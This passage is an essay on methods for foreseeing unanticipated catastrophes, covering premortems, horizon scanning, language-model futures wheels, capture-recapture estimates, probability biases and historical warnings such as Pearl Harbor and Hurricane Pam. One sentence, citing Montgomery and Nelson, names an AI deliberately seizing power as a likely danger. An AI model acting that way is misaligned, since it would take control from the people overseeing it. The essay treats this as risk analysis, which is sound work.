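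### Working backwards from a collapse

A team can also assume that the collapse has happened and look for its cause. For example, the leader of an exercise might describe the same country forty years from now, when the towns have no running water even though the wells are full, the electricity works and the warehouses hold plenty of spare parts. The team then has to explain how this happened.

The leader has ruled out the usual answers, so the participants consider the repairs. One suggests that nobody knew how to fit the parts. Another asks why no one noticed sooner, and a third replies that hardly any pumps had broken in thirty years. They still need to explain why all the towns lost their water at once. The government might have bought all the pumps in the same decade, so they wore out at about the same time, after the last experienced technicians had retired.

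The HAZOP table contains both halves of this scenario, in the rows for "no" and "more", but the procedure gave nobody a reason to connect them. Working backwards led participants to connect them because they had to explain the whole outcome. Officials could now check how many technicians under fifty have ever repaired a pump, and how many pumps are the same age. They could also have trainees take a working pump apart every year, at little cost.

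The best-studied version of this method is the premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised for business projects in 2007. According to Collins in *The premortem*, the leader briefs a team on the plan, then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Members independently write down every reason they can think of for the failure. They take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the group has recorded them all. The manager then uses the list to improve the plan.

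Supporters often cite a figure of 30% from a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to Collins, the study found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might happen. It did not assess whether the reasons were any good, so the extra ones may have been bad. Klein, however, reported that the technique had improved people's ability to "correctly identify" reasons by 30%.

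An experiment published by Gallop and colleagues in 2016 comes closer to testing whether the method finds real problems. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either the premortem or ordinary brainstorming. Each team then had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. The plan came from a real project that had run into serious problems its managers had not foreseen. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used.

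The premortem teams found more risks that the panel considered both creative and plausible. They were also better at finding the unforeseen problems from the real project. This is good evidence by the standards of the field, because the teams' answers could be checked against problems that had actually occurred. But the test covered only one project and about twenty teams, and the method may work less well for existential risks, since engineers can imagine a faulty fuse far more easily than a new way for civilisation to end.

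Other experiments have mostly measured confidence. In 2010 Elizabeth Veinott and colleagues asked 178 students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an influenza outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop among 53 students who considered a plan for responding to a security breach at their university. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference between groups and individuals in confidence or understanding. This is at most weak evidence against Schelling's view that other people supply missing ideas, because the experiment was small and did not compare the ideas the students produced.

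Premortems can also steer people towards the wrong causes. Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, found that people who did one became less overconfident but were more inclined to blame an imagined failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, than on their own skill or effort. Members of a government who imagined their country's collapse might think of foreign enemies before their own ministries. A leader can partly correct for this by ruling out outside causes in the opening description, as in the exercise with the pumps.

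Klein's examples suggest that the ideas in a premortem usually come from what somebody in the room already knows, and that the exercise gives them a reason to say it. In a military project, a team member who had been silent until then pointed out that the software would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers already knew of a shortcut that would solve the problem but had been reluctant to mention it. In another organisation, a premortem revealed that a project left too little time to prepare for an approaching corporate review, which nobody had brought up in a ninety-minute meeting. A premortem can therefore bring out ideas that people have forgotten or kept to themselves, but it cannot supply ideas that would never occur to any of them.

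RAND's "Day After" games combine this approach with a crisis game. Participants first deal with a crisis in an imagined future, then return to the present and discuss what people could have done beforehand to make a good response more likely.

### Horizon scanning

Horizon scanners ask people in many fields outside their own group for early signs of change, such as an odd laboratory result or an unfamiliar product, and write a short summary of each. Participants score the items for novelty and importance, investigate the most promising ones, discuss them and score them again. They publish the items that score highest.

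A change can enter the list even if only one person has noticed it, so a scan can include things its organisers would never have thought of. Mirror life would have been a good candidate, because a few researchers had discussed its dangers for decades. But a scan cannot pick up something that nobody has noticed. The scoring may also remove the strangest items, which are the most likely to interest someone looking for unanticipated failures. Organisers could reduce this problem by also publishing the rejected items.

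Conservation scientists led by William Sutherland have carried out a horizon scan every year since 2009, and they reviewed the first one ten years later. One of its fifteen topics, microplastic pollution, had grown from a specialist subject into a worldwide concern, while others had had much less effect. Marine biologists had been publishing on microplastics for several years before the first scan, so Sutherland's group recognised the danger early but did not discover it.

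A review of the scan's own list can show which topics faded, but not how many important developments the scan missed. To measure completeness, reviewers would need an independent list of the decade's most important environmental changes. If that list had twenty entries and the scan included five of them, the scan would be 25% complete, even if all fifteen of its own topics had turned out to matter.

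### Futures wheels run by language models

Software can now produce far more scenarios than a workshop. Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, used language models to run a futures wheel, a method futurists have practised since the 1970s. Participants write a new development in the centre of a page and ask what would happen next. They then ask the same about each answer, and after about three rounds have a branching map of consequences.

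The researchers ran the wheel 30 times for each of four uses of artificial intelligence: a chatbot companion, a talking toy for children, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an imagined app that connects people who want an assisted death with providers. Each run had six agents, copies of a language model with attitudes ranging from alarmed to enthusiastic, which worked separately through three rounds. The model then sorted the results into risks and benefits, and another model removed duplicates. In one chain of events, families begin talking to a griefbot every day, relatives go to court over its misuse, and the courts become overloaded.

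The agents produced on average 86 consequences for the toy and 110 for the griefbot, which came down to 27 and 47 distinct risks. For comparison, the researchers recruited 42 experts and 42 laypeople, who filled in futures wheels on their own or with optional help from AI:

| Source | Distinct risks per use |
|---|---|
| Language-model agents | 27–47 |
| Experts without AI | 7–17 |
| Laypeople without AI | 14–20 |
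| Experts with AI | 23–32 |
| Laypeople with AI | 13–23 |

A separate group of 170 experts then rated the risks without knowing where they came from, and considered 93% of the agents' risks systemic, meaning that the harm could spread widely through society. The human lists usually scored much lower. For example, only 12% of the griefbot risks that experts listed without AI counted as systemic. Wording may explain part of this gap, since the agents tended to describe harms on a national or worldwide scale, while laypeople wrote about what might happen to a person.

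The number of distinct risks also overstates the variety of what the agents found. Three of the 31 griefbot risks that Fröhling and colleagues list as representative describe mental health services facing more demand. In the one run they examined closely, removing duplicates only reduced 27 risks to 25. Even the griefbot risks averaged only 2.99 on a five-point scale of novelty. For every use, raters also considered the risks likely and serious on average. These risks included the collapse of the legal and moral frameworks for personal identity. Such ratings show what experts find convincing, and nobody yet knows which of these harms will occur.

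Seven specialists reviewed the lists for the three less mature uses. They found the lists broad, and one said they had never thought of a few of the risks in that form. This is some evidence that a language model can act as Schelling's other player. But the specialists also added 19 risks that the agents had missed. For example, a child might tell only the toy about abuse, and the information might never reach a school or the police. Another added risk was that discarded toys would add to electronic waste. The agents had listed no environmental risks.

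Fröhling and colleagues warn that language models extrapolate from existing text and tend to reproduce familiar views. They conclude that the risks are new arrangements of things people have already anticipated, rather than true "unknown unknowns". New arrangements can still be valuable, as the scenario about the pumps shows, and stronger models may do better. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini largely because it was cheap and fast. In trial runs, the larger GPT-5 produced about 122 consequences per run, compared with 81 for GPT-4.1 mini.

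All of these risks come from particular products. The agents were not asked to find ways for civilisation to fail, and nobody has shown that success with toys and chatbots would carry over to that task. Specialists judging claims about a worldwide collapse would also lack the kind of experience that helps them judge claims about children's toys.

### Fiction

Novelists are free to imagine strange disasters, but they often spend little time on the cause. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* discusses a novel in which nuclear war begins after Albania bombs Naples. Someone then bombs Tel Aviv, and the fighting spreads through Cairo and Washington to Russia and China. The essay calls this origin "sketchy and ironic", because the story takes the war for granted. That is enough for a novel about the survivors, but an analyst would want to know why each government acted as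 it did.

Some fictional scenarios come from analysts. The India Forum (2025) reports that Schelling said one of his articles had influenced Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*. An analyst who treated the film as an independent source would partly be reusing the profession's own ideas. Fiction is most useful as raw material that analysts can take apart, supply with plausible causes and compare with what specialists know.

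### Estimating what the searches have missed

A long list of scenarios may still omit most of the possible ones. Ecologists face a similar problem when estimating how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and later take a second catch. If few fish in the second catch have marks, the lake probably contains many that nobody has caught. Software engineers have adapted this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many faults remain in a program after several people have inspected it.

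It could also provide a rough check on scenario generation. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that two teams work separately. The first finds 40 scenarios and the second finds 30, and 12 of them appear on both lists. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the scenarios there are, then its own 30 scenarios are 30% of the total, which must be 100. In general, the estimate is

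*N* = (*n*₁ × *n*₂) / *m* = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers that the teams found and *m* is the number they have in common. Together they have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different scenarios, so about 42 are missing.

The calculation assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that the second team is as likely to find a scenario the first team found as one it missed. Real teams read the same books and follow the same news, so they tend to find the same scenarios. Suppose a popular documentary leads both teams to the same eight additional scenarios, and each team finds these instead of eight that only it would have found. The teams still find 40 and 30 scenarios, but now have 20 in common. The estimated total falls to 60, and since the teams have found 50 different scenarios, only ten appear to be missing. The formula therefore makes the search look more complete,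 even though the teams have found fewer different scenarios.

Dangers that neither team could think of cause a worse error. If there are another 100 of these, the teams will still find 40 and 30 dangers, with 12 in common, and the estimate will still be 100, although the true number is 200 and 142 are missing from both lists. Schelling's theorem applies to the statistics too, because the overlap between two lists gives no information about dangers that would never occur to anyone on either team. The estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum, at least when the teams think alike. If the teams are chosen for their different backgrounds, their lists may overlap too little, which would push the estimate up.

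The same caution applies to a search that stops producing new ideas. In the futures-wheel study, the number of distinct risks levelled off after about 20 of the 30 runs. The researchers took this as a sign that they had done enough runs, which was probably true for that model and those prompts, but the domain leaders then found 19 more risks. Adding a different kind of searcher tests completeness much better than running the same one again.

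Analysts would also have to agree on when two scenarios are the same. Their lists will overlap heavily and look nearly complete if they count every shortage of clean water as one scenario, but will hardly overlap if they distinguish shortages by the make of pump that failed.

### How to test whether a search finds real dangers

Neither a long list nor a high estimate of completeness shows that any danger on the list is real. A test that *Predicting the Past* (2026) proposes for historians could help. They would write down what they think happened where the historical record has a gap, along with their assumptions, and later compare these predictions with newly discovered or declassified documents.

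Researchers could test scenario methods in the same way. A team might study what outsiders knew about a country's electricity grid or nuclear forces in 1980, write down ways they could have failed, and seal the list. When the government declassified its accident reports, independent referees would look for matches. The accidents have already happened, so nobody has to wait for a new disaster, and the team can't remember the answers because the files are still secret.

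The comparison group matters as much as the answer key. It should consist of specialists with the same time and money who study the system in their usual way, since scientists discovered nuclear winter through ordinary research. Referees should fix the rules for a match in advance and count false leads as well as successes. Suppose a scenario team writes 200 scenarios, of which five match real accidents, while the specialists write 20, of which four match. The scenario team has found one more danger but has also produced 179 more false leads. Dismissing these would take a specialist about a month of work at an hour each, but nearly fifteen years at a month each.

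A good result would show that a method can find hidden failures in a power grid, but not that it can find ways civilisation could collapse. To test that, researchers would need to keep a dated register of scenarios and ask specialists to investigate a random sample of them, along with an equal number of dangers that other specialists had proposed by ordinary means. Calculation or a safe experiment might confirm a mechanism long before it harmed anyone. If the specialists confirmed several dangers from the register that no existing list contained, sceptics would have to accept that deliberate searching works. If they confirmed none in twenty years, while ordinary research kept finding such dangers, the money would be better spent on ordinary research.

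## Whether detailed scenarios distort estimates of probability

Specialists cannot investigate every scenario on a register, so somebody has to judge which ones are likely enough to deserve the effort. Psychologists have found errors in opposite directions in such judgements. People neglect causes that are missing from a list, so they underestimate unforeseen dangers. But they also tend to find an event more likely once they have been given a scenario describing how it could happen.

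### A car that will not start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, measured how much people neglect causes missing from a fault tree. The full tree for "a car fails to start" had seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Experienced mechanics imagined 100 cars that would not start and estimated how many belonged under each branch. Another group did the same with three of the branches removed. Removing branches does not change why cars fail, so all the cases from the missing branches should have moved to "all other problems".

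When three branches were removed from the tree, the mechanics' figure for "all other problems" rose by only about half as much as it should have, and people who were not mechanics neglected the missing causes even more. Suppose, with invented figures, that a group shown the full tree puts 40 cases under those three branches and 6 under "all other problems". A group shown the tree without them should put 46 under "all other problems". If the figure rises by only half as much, it reaches 26, and the other 20 cases go to the remaining branches, which then seem to cause more failures although nothing about them has changed.

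The experiment compared estimates with those people gave when they saw the full tree, not with a count of real breakdowns. It therefore shows that estimates depend on the diagram, but it does not show which diagram gives more accurate ones.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people neglect causes missing from a fault tree. People may fail to think of the missing causes. They may be unsure where a cause belongs, and count an ignition fault as an engine problem. Or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. For a list of existential risks, each explanation would call for a different remedy: a wider search, clearer categories, or a statement that the list is incomplete.

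The mechanics had probably repaired cars with every one of the missing faults. Nobody has that kind of experience with the collapse of civilisation, so people could neglect its unlisted causes even more. But people who publish estimates of existential risk often deliberately consider this problem. Ord, for example, rates unforeseen man-made risks above most of the hazards he names, so a published figure for residual risk is not necessarily too low.

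### How descriptions affect probabilities

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. If *s*(*A*) is the support for one description and *s*(*B*) the support for its alternative, the judged probability of *A* is

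*s*(*A*) / [*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)].

The important assumption is that a broad description usually has less support than a list of its parts. "A disease" brings fewer possibilities to mind than "influenza, a bacterial infection or a virus from a laboratory".

Suppose a national power cut had exactly one of three possible causes: faulty equipment, sabotage or an operator's mistake. Each has a support of 2 when named. An investigator who compares sabotage with the other two causes by name will give it a probability of 2 / (2 + 4), or one third. But an investigator who compares it with "anything else" may give that phrase a support of only 3, and sabotage then gets 2 / (2 + 3), or 40%. If three investigators each judge a different cause this way, their probabilities add up to 120%.

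Tversky and Koehler's experiments supported the main predictions. Listing the possibilities within an event raised its judged probability, and listing those within the alternative lowered it. The sum of the separate estimates exceeded one by more when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies. Physicians who read short case descriptions likewise tended to discount diagnoses and outcomes that were not explicitly listed.

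The theory suggests that if a volcanologist, a virologist and a specialist in nuclear war each estimate an existential risk by comparing one vivid hazard with a vague alternative, the sum of their estimates will be too high. Someone who estimates the total without listing any causes may put it too low.

Analysts can't remove this effect with a standard correction. Support theory requires the judged probabilities of an event and its complement to add up to exactly one, but in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues report experiments in which the totals were sometimes above one and sometimes below. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting one branch of the car tree into two made it seem more important, but that adding detail within the branches had only small effects. The way an analyst divides the possibilities may therefore matter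 more than the amount of detail given for each.

A recent replication, *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025), supports this with reservations. It used 603 American participants to repeat four studies from a 2003 article. The original researchers had asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, and others for the probability that the hottest day would be Sunday. The questions mean the same thing, but the first suggests two possibilities and the second suggests seven, so people who know nothing about the weather may start from one half when asked the first and one seventh when asked the second.

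Ding and Feldman registered their method and criteria for success in advance, and judged the replication mostly successful. But the effects were weaker than in the original, and one of the weather-style questions and the betting study gave no consistent support. In the original betting study, 23% of participants chose a risky option when the wording suggested two possibilities, compared with 11% when it suggested more. The replication is therefore better evidence that wording changes people's estimates than that it changes what they do.

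These effects could be large for residual risk, because there are so few data to pull an estimate away from its starting point. The number of possibilities an expert has in mind depends on how the question is presented, not on how large the danger is. An expert asked "Will an unforeseen cause destroy civilisation, or not?" has two in mind, while one who sees unforeseen causes at the bottom of a list of twelve risks has at least twelve.

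### The conjunction fallacy

Two events together cannot be more probable than either of them alone. A flood caused by an earthquake is still a flood, so it cannot be more probable than a flood in general. People who judge the combination more probable commit the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that added detail can distort estimates of probability. Participants read about a fictional woman called Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned about discrimination, and ranked eight statements about her by probability. On average, they mistakenly considered it more likely that Linda was a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. Doctoral students who had taken several advanced courses in probability and statistics did the same. Feminism made the combined statement fit Linda's description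 better, and when the researchers left out the description of her personality, almost everyone avoided the mistake, so the length of the statement alone does not explain it.

One objection is that participants took "bank teller" to mean a teller who is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman therefore also used bets on a die with four green and two red faces. In one version, 59 people chose between the sequences red-green-red-red-red and red-green-red-red-red-green. The longer sequence contains the shorter one and is less likely, but 63% preferred it, apparently because its share of green was more typical. When another group was shown two arguments about a similar problem, 76% recognised the valid one over one based on how typical the sequence looked.

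Causes can produce the same error as personalities. The researchers asked separate groups about the chance of an event in 1983, either alone or together with a possible cause. Students judged the flood, which would drown more than 1,000 people in North America, and participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul judged the other two events. Most of the congress participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Their average estimates (geometric means) were:

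| Event in 1983 | Alone | With a cause |
|---|---|---|
| A deadly flood / one set off by a Californian earthquake | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations / they do so and Russia invades Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% / it does so and oil prices rise sharply | 0.22% | 0.36% |

The forecasters gave the combination of invasion and suspension more than three times the probability of suspension alone. The difference is only a third of a percentage point, but that is more than Ord's estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war. When probabilities are very small, an error that looks trivial can therefore change how risks are ranked.

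Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when people estimate how likely a cause and its effect are to occur together, they find it natural to ask how likely the effect is if the cause occurs. That probability may be high, which raises their estimate for the two together. In other problems, a suggested motive made a crime seem more likely when the motive explained the crime well, seemed fairly likely itself and was not obvious beforehand. A good scenario for an unanticipated failure has all of these features, because its author looks for a cause that nobody had thought of and then makes each step sound reasonable.

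### Multiplying the steps

A simple calculation shows how much a reasonable-sounding story can mislead. Suppose that the packaging-compound scenario has five steps: use, approval, worldwide spread, infertility in the next generation and the failure of medicine to find a remedy. Give each step a probability of 0.7 on the assumption that all the earlier steps have happened. These figures are far too generous, but the probability of the whole sequence is still only

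0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17.

A reader who finds every step likely may feel that the whole story is likely too, even though its probability on these figures is only about one in six.

Critics can misuse the same calculation by dividing the scenario into smaller steps without giving each one a higher probability. Twenty steps at 0.7 each, for example, give a result below one in a thousand. Splitting each of the five steps into two equally likely parts should instead give ten steps with a probability of about 0.84 each, and their product is still 0.17. Before accepting a very low figure, readers can check whether the critic judged each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened, since a compound that has already spread worldwide has clearly got past the regulators.

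People also underestimate the probability of an outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways. In Manheim's model of a system with many parts, for example, a breakdown can be likely even though no single fault would make a convincing story of how it happens. Tversky and Kahneman warned that using scenarios to assess probability favours a sequence of likely steps over a failure that could come from many unlikely causes. Someone who assesses risks to civilisation one scenario at a time could therefore overestimate the probability of every scenario and still underestimate the total risk.

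### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied political experts' forecasts for about twenty years for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He borrowed an old contrast between foxes, who draw on many ideas, and hedgehogs, who explain most things with one. LeCompte, reviewing the book, reports that the self-critical foxes consistently forecast better than the more rigid hedgehogs, who predicted too much change.

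Tetlock also tested how scenarios affect such experts' probability estimates. He asked them how likely various futures were for Canada and Japan, and had them consider more detailed versions of those futures. The futures were mutually exclusive, so their probabilities should have added up to no more than one. After the exercise the total exceeded one, and the foxes inflated their estimates more than the hedgehogs did.

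This result is awkward for advocates of scenario generation, who would want foxes on their teams. Hedgehogs can dismiss any scenario that conflicts with a favourite theory, whereas foxes are likely to find most scenarios at least partly plausible. The same openness helps foxes to learn. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, foxes who met a surprising result changed their minds by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by only 19%. Excluding everyone who finds scenarios persuasive might therefore leave mainly people who learn little from events.

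Organisers can ask each participant to make the probabilities add up to one. This removes the contradiction but not necessarily the bias, because a future described in five detailed versions may still get too large a share of the total. A later forecasting tournament trained some participants to consider more futures while avoiding incoherent scenarios and totals above one. Others were taught to start from how often similar events had happened, which is good advice for wars and elections but harder to apply to the end of civilisation.

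### Good stories about extinction

Bostrom had already raised a related concern in 2002, which he called good-story bias. He argued that people get much of their sense of what is realistic from films and novels, which have to entertain, so they may overestimate the probability of disasters that make good stories. He noted that a film in which humanity suddenly died out, without warning and without being replaced, would be less fun to watch than one in which heroes fight off an invasion, although sudden extinction may be much more probable.

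His argument fits what psychologists know about availability, the habit of judging an event's probability by how easily examples come to mind, though he did not base it on an experiment. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities* notes that both remembered and imagined examples can have this effect. A danger with a villain and a turning point is easier to imagine than a slow failure of maintenance, so a team may think of it first and judge it more likely. Montgomery and Nelson give the example of an artificial intelligence that exterminates humanity to make paperclips. They consider the story extraordinarily implausible and complain that it distracts people from more likely dangers, such as an AI that deliberately seizes power.

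Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of artificial intelligence, applied the psychological research to existential risk more generally in *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008). He warned that extra detail can make a forecast sound more plausible while making it less probable. He also warned against using the research as an easy way to dismiss uncomfortable ideas, since almost any argument resembles some known bias. Someone who thinks a scenario is wrong should first look for the error in its facts or reasoning, because knowing that people tend to overrate vivid stories doesn't show that a particular story is false.

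Public debate can add to the distortion. In the 1970s biologists paused some of their work on combining DNA from different organisms because it might be dangerous. By one contemporary account, the most frightening scenarios then got the most publicity, and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. Even if the writer of a scenario says clearly that a danger is only possible, newspapers may leave that out.

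### When an improbable scenario is still worth having

Advocates can reply that a scenario can be useful even if it is unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman themselves thought that scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible, and set bounds on its probability. For example, one sound mechanism is enough to refute an official's claim that no industrial chemical could threaten human survival, even if the full scenario is improbable.

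A class of failures can also be much more probable than any of its members. Suppose that a new chemical could cause a global catastrophe in 500 ways, that no two can happen together, and that each has a probability of one in 10,000 over a century. The probability that one of them happens is 5%. An analyst who described any one of them in detail would almost certainly get the details wrong, but would be right to take the class seriously.

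The conjunction rule supports this reply up to a point. A class is at least as probable as each of its members, so a sound estimate for one scenario sets a minimum for the whole class. The errors in the forecasting experiments could also lie in either estimate. If 3.1% was reasonable for a flood caused by an earthquake, the students who said 2.2% for any flood had underestimated the probability, perhaps because they forgot about earthquakes. The detailed description would then have corrected the kind of neglect that Fischhoff and colleagues found. If 2.2% was about right, the description misled people. The experiment shows that the answers are inconsistent, but it does not show which explanation is correct.

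The reply works best when an analyst estimates the probability of the class separately, or when a precaution is cheap and useful against many of its members. Testing whether the offspring of exposed animals are fertile might catch many harmful compounds, so regulators don't need a precise probability for the one in the scenario. The reply is much weaker support for an expensive measure against a single sequence of events. A government that wanted to ban all food packaging because of this scenario would need to know how likely the scenario was. The possibility that some chemical might one day cause a catastrophe would not be enough to justify the ban.

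A large number of scenarios also does not show that the class is probable. If each of the 500 ways has a probability of one in a billion, the total is only one in two million. Someone using a language model could write another 500 in an afternoon without making the world more dangerous. A writer who points to the size of the class should therefore give some reason beyond the stories themselves to think that its members have more than a negligible chance of happening.

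Refusing to give any number can also hide a bad estimate. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities* describes words such as "possible" and "probable" as a common source of ambiguity. One reader may take "possible" to mean one in ten and another one in a million. Montgomery and Nelson also warn that fear makes people confuse being vulnerable with being at risk. Readers can still guess a probability when the writer leaves it out. Even a rough range, with the reasons for it, would give them an estimate to dispute.

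### An experiment that could settle the matter

Existing experiments mostly compare one set of judgements with another. To find out whether scenarios make estimates worse, researchers would have to compare the judgements with what actually happened. They cannot do this for extinction, but they could do it for severe events that are rare in any one place but fairly common worldwide, such as a power cut that leaves a million people without electricity for a day, a bank failure that closes a country's payment system, or an industrial accident that kills a hundred people.

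They could write several thousand questions about such events in particular countries over the next year, and randomly assign forecasters to see them in one of four forms:

- the outcome alone
- the outcome with a list of causes, ending in "all other causes"
- the outcome with a detailed scenario that leads to it
- the outcome with that scenario and an equally detailed account of how the country avoids it

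All the forecasters would estimate the probability of the outcome from any cause. Those who read a scenario would also estimate the probability of that exact sequence, so that the researchers could check whether they had confused the two. At the end of the year, the researchers would compare each group's average estimate with the share of the events that had occurred. If the forecasters who saw only the outcome came closest, the scenarios had distorted the other forecasters' judgement. If those who saw only the outcome guessed too low and the scenario readers came closer, the scenarios had corrected a tendency to neglect unlisted causes.

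The number of questions matters because the differences may be small. Suppose one group's estimates average 2.2% and another's 3.1%, as they did for the flood. With 1,000 questions, the groups would expect 22 and 31 events, and chance alone could account for a gap of nine. With 5,000 questions, they would expect 110 and 155, a gap more than four times the usual random variation. Disasters in neighbouring countries often happen together, so the researchers would need more questions or several years of results.

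To learn something about catastrophes, researchers should include events of very different sizes, such as accidents that kill ten, a hundred or a thousand people, and check whether the effect of a scenario grows as events become rarer and worse. The same forecasters could also estimate the risk of a global catastrophe in each of the four forms. Nobody could score those estimates, but a scenario that tripled them would be more suspect if scenarios had also made the forecasters overestimate ordinary disasters, particularly the largest ones. If scenarios had made the forecasts of ordinary disasters more accurate at every size, sceptics would need another reason to prefer the lower estimate.

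## Whether specific scenarios change decisions more than general warnings do

Advocates of scenario generation expect officials to act more readily on a concrete sequence of events than on a general warning, because the sequence gives them something definite to check and prevent. The most useful evidence for testing this comes from disasters that people had described or warned about beforehand.

### Pearl Harbor and the call for imagination

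In his foreword to *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter's study of the 1941 Japanese attack, Schelling explained why officials overlook such dangers. He wrote that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable" (reprinted on the business blog SKMurphy, 2018). A possibility they have never seriously considered looks strange to them, so they assume it is unlikely and see no need to consider it.

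Schelling thought that few governments had ever been more alert than the American government in 1941, but its officials were so busy with the Japanese moves they considered obvious that they neglected the one Japan made. He blamed a "poverty of expectations", meaning a preoccupation with a few dangers that were familiar rather than likely. He thought this was hard to correct because the planners with real influence also have to manage alliances, budget hearings and public debate, all of which seem to require a few vivid, oversimplified dangers.

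A detailed scenario can help, because officials who have worked through a possibility no longer find it strange. But it can also become one of the few vivid dangers that distract officials from the rest. Schelling's argument therefore supports considering many scenarios more than making any one of them memorable.

The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 listed a failure of imagination among the causes and called on the government to make imagination a routine part of its work. Yet, as SKMurphy points out, Tom Clancy's novel *Debt of Honor* (1994) had already ended with an airliner crashing into the Capitol in Washington and killing most of the country's leaders. Millions of people could have read the scenario, but its publication didn't make anyone responsible for acting on it.

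Hoffman (2018), in *On Anticipating Surprise*, argues that most strategic shocks were foreseen, but that institutions ignored the warnings because acting on them would have required unwelcome changes. He wants senior officials to debate several possible futures themselves, since a study left to their staff may go unused. The advice is sensible, but it rests on examples and his own experience of such exercises. He doesn't compare officials who used scenarios with similar officials who received only a warning.

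### Precise warnings and foiled attacks

Erik Dahl, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, doubts that imagination was what was missing. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), he compared attacks that succeeded with attacks that failed:

- He set Pearl Harbor against the Battle of Midway six months later, when American intelligence supplied specific information about Japanese plans and commanders believed it.
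- He examined nine more cases of conventional attack, from the start of the Korean War to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait.
- He compared the 1998 bombings of American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania and the attacks of September 2001 with a 1993 plot against New York that the authorities stopped.

Officials often knew in general terms that an enemy meant to do harm, as before the embassy bombings, but this was not enough to prevent an attack. Dahl argues that they succeeded when they had precise intelligence about a particular attack and were willing to act on it. According to a summary by START, a research consortium on terrorism, he concluded that prevention requires better collection of such intelligence and receptive decision-makers, "not more imagination or better analysis".

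Even a precise warning can fail to change a decision. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, published by the US Army War College, cites research showing that intelligence agencies gave clear warning of the Korean War, the Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Presidents and defence officials largely failed to recognise these warnings because they were pursuing other policies. This fits Dahl's condition that officials must be receptive, but researchers need to measure receptiveness separately from whether officials acted, or the condition will be true by definition.

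In two of the successes Dahl describes, a recent disaster had made officials more willing to listen. Commanders at Midway remembered Pearl Harbor, and the authorities in New York had just dealt with the first bombing of the World Trade Center. People who warn of human extinction can't rely on an earlier example to persuade officials.

Herman Reinhold, who reviewed *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* for the US Air Force's university press, found the case for Dahl's thesis convincing overall but thought the nine shorter cases were too cursory and too focused on the American point of view. A warning can change a decision only if leaders have a useful way to act on it, and Reinhold also asked what the United States could have done to prevent the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan, even if its leaders had listened.

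Dahl's finding gives little direct support to scenario generation. An attack has a planner, so a spy or codebreaker may discover the target and the date, but nobody would be planning the harm from the packaging compound, and there would be no message to intercept. The warnings in Dahl's cases were also precise because someone had obtained evidence, whereas the details of an invented scenario come from its author. The nearest equivalent to an intercepted message would be a bad result from the animal fertility tests, and Dahl's cases suggest that such a result would influence regulators more than the story that prompted the tests.

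### Hurricane Pam

In July 2004, 270 experts gathered in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, to plan for an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) directed the $1 million project, which began with an eight-day simulation, according to the Sun Journal (2005). Thirteen months later, Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans.

The scenario was detailed and in many ways accurate. Mother Jones' *Remembering Hurricane Pam* (2005) describes an imaginary slow-moving storm with winds of 120 miles per hour that pushed water over the city's levees. More than a million people left their homes, and the storm destroyed between 500,000 and 600,000 buildings. Estimates of the death toll ranged from 25,000 to 100,000. Katrina also forced more than a million people to leave, but it killed fewer than 2,000.

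The exercise led to some action. Participants drew up a plan that included 1,000 shelters, and state and local officials later argued that they had used ideas from the exercise to reduce the harm from Katrina. As Katrina approached, FEMA staff also compared it with Pam, warning in their slides that the real storm could be worse than the imaginary one, according to a US Senate committee's report, *Hurricane Katrina* (2006).

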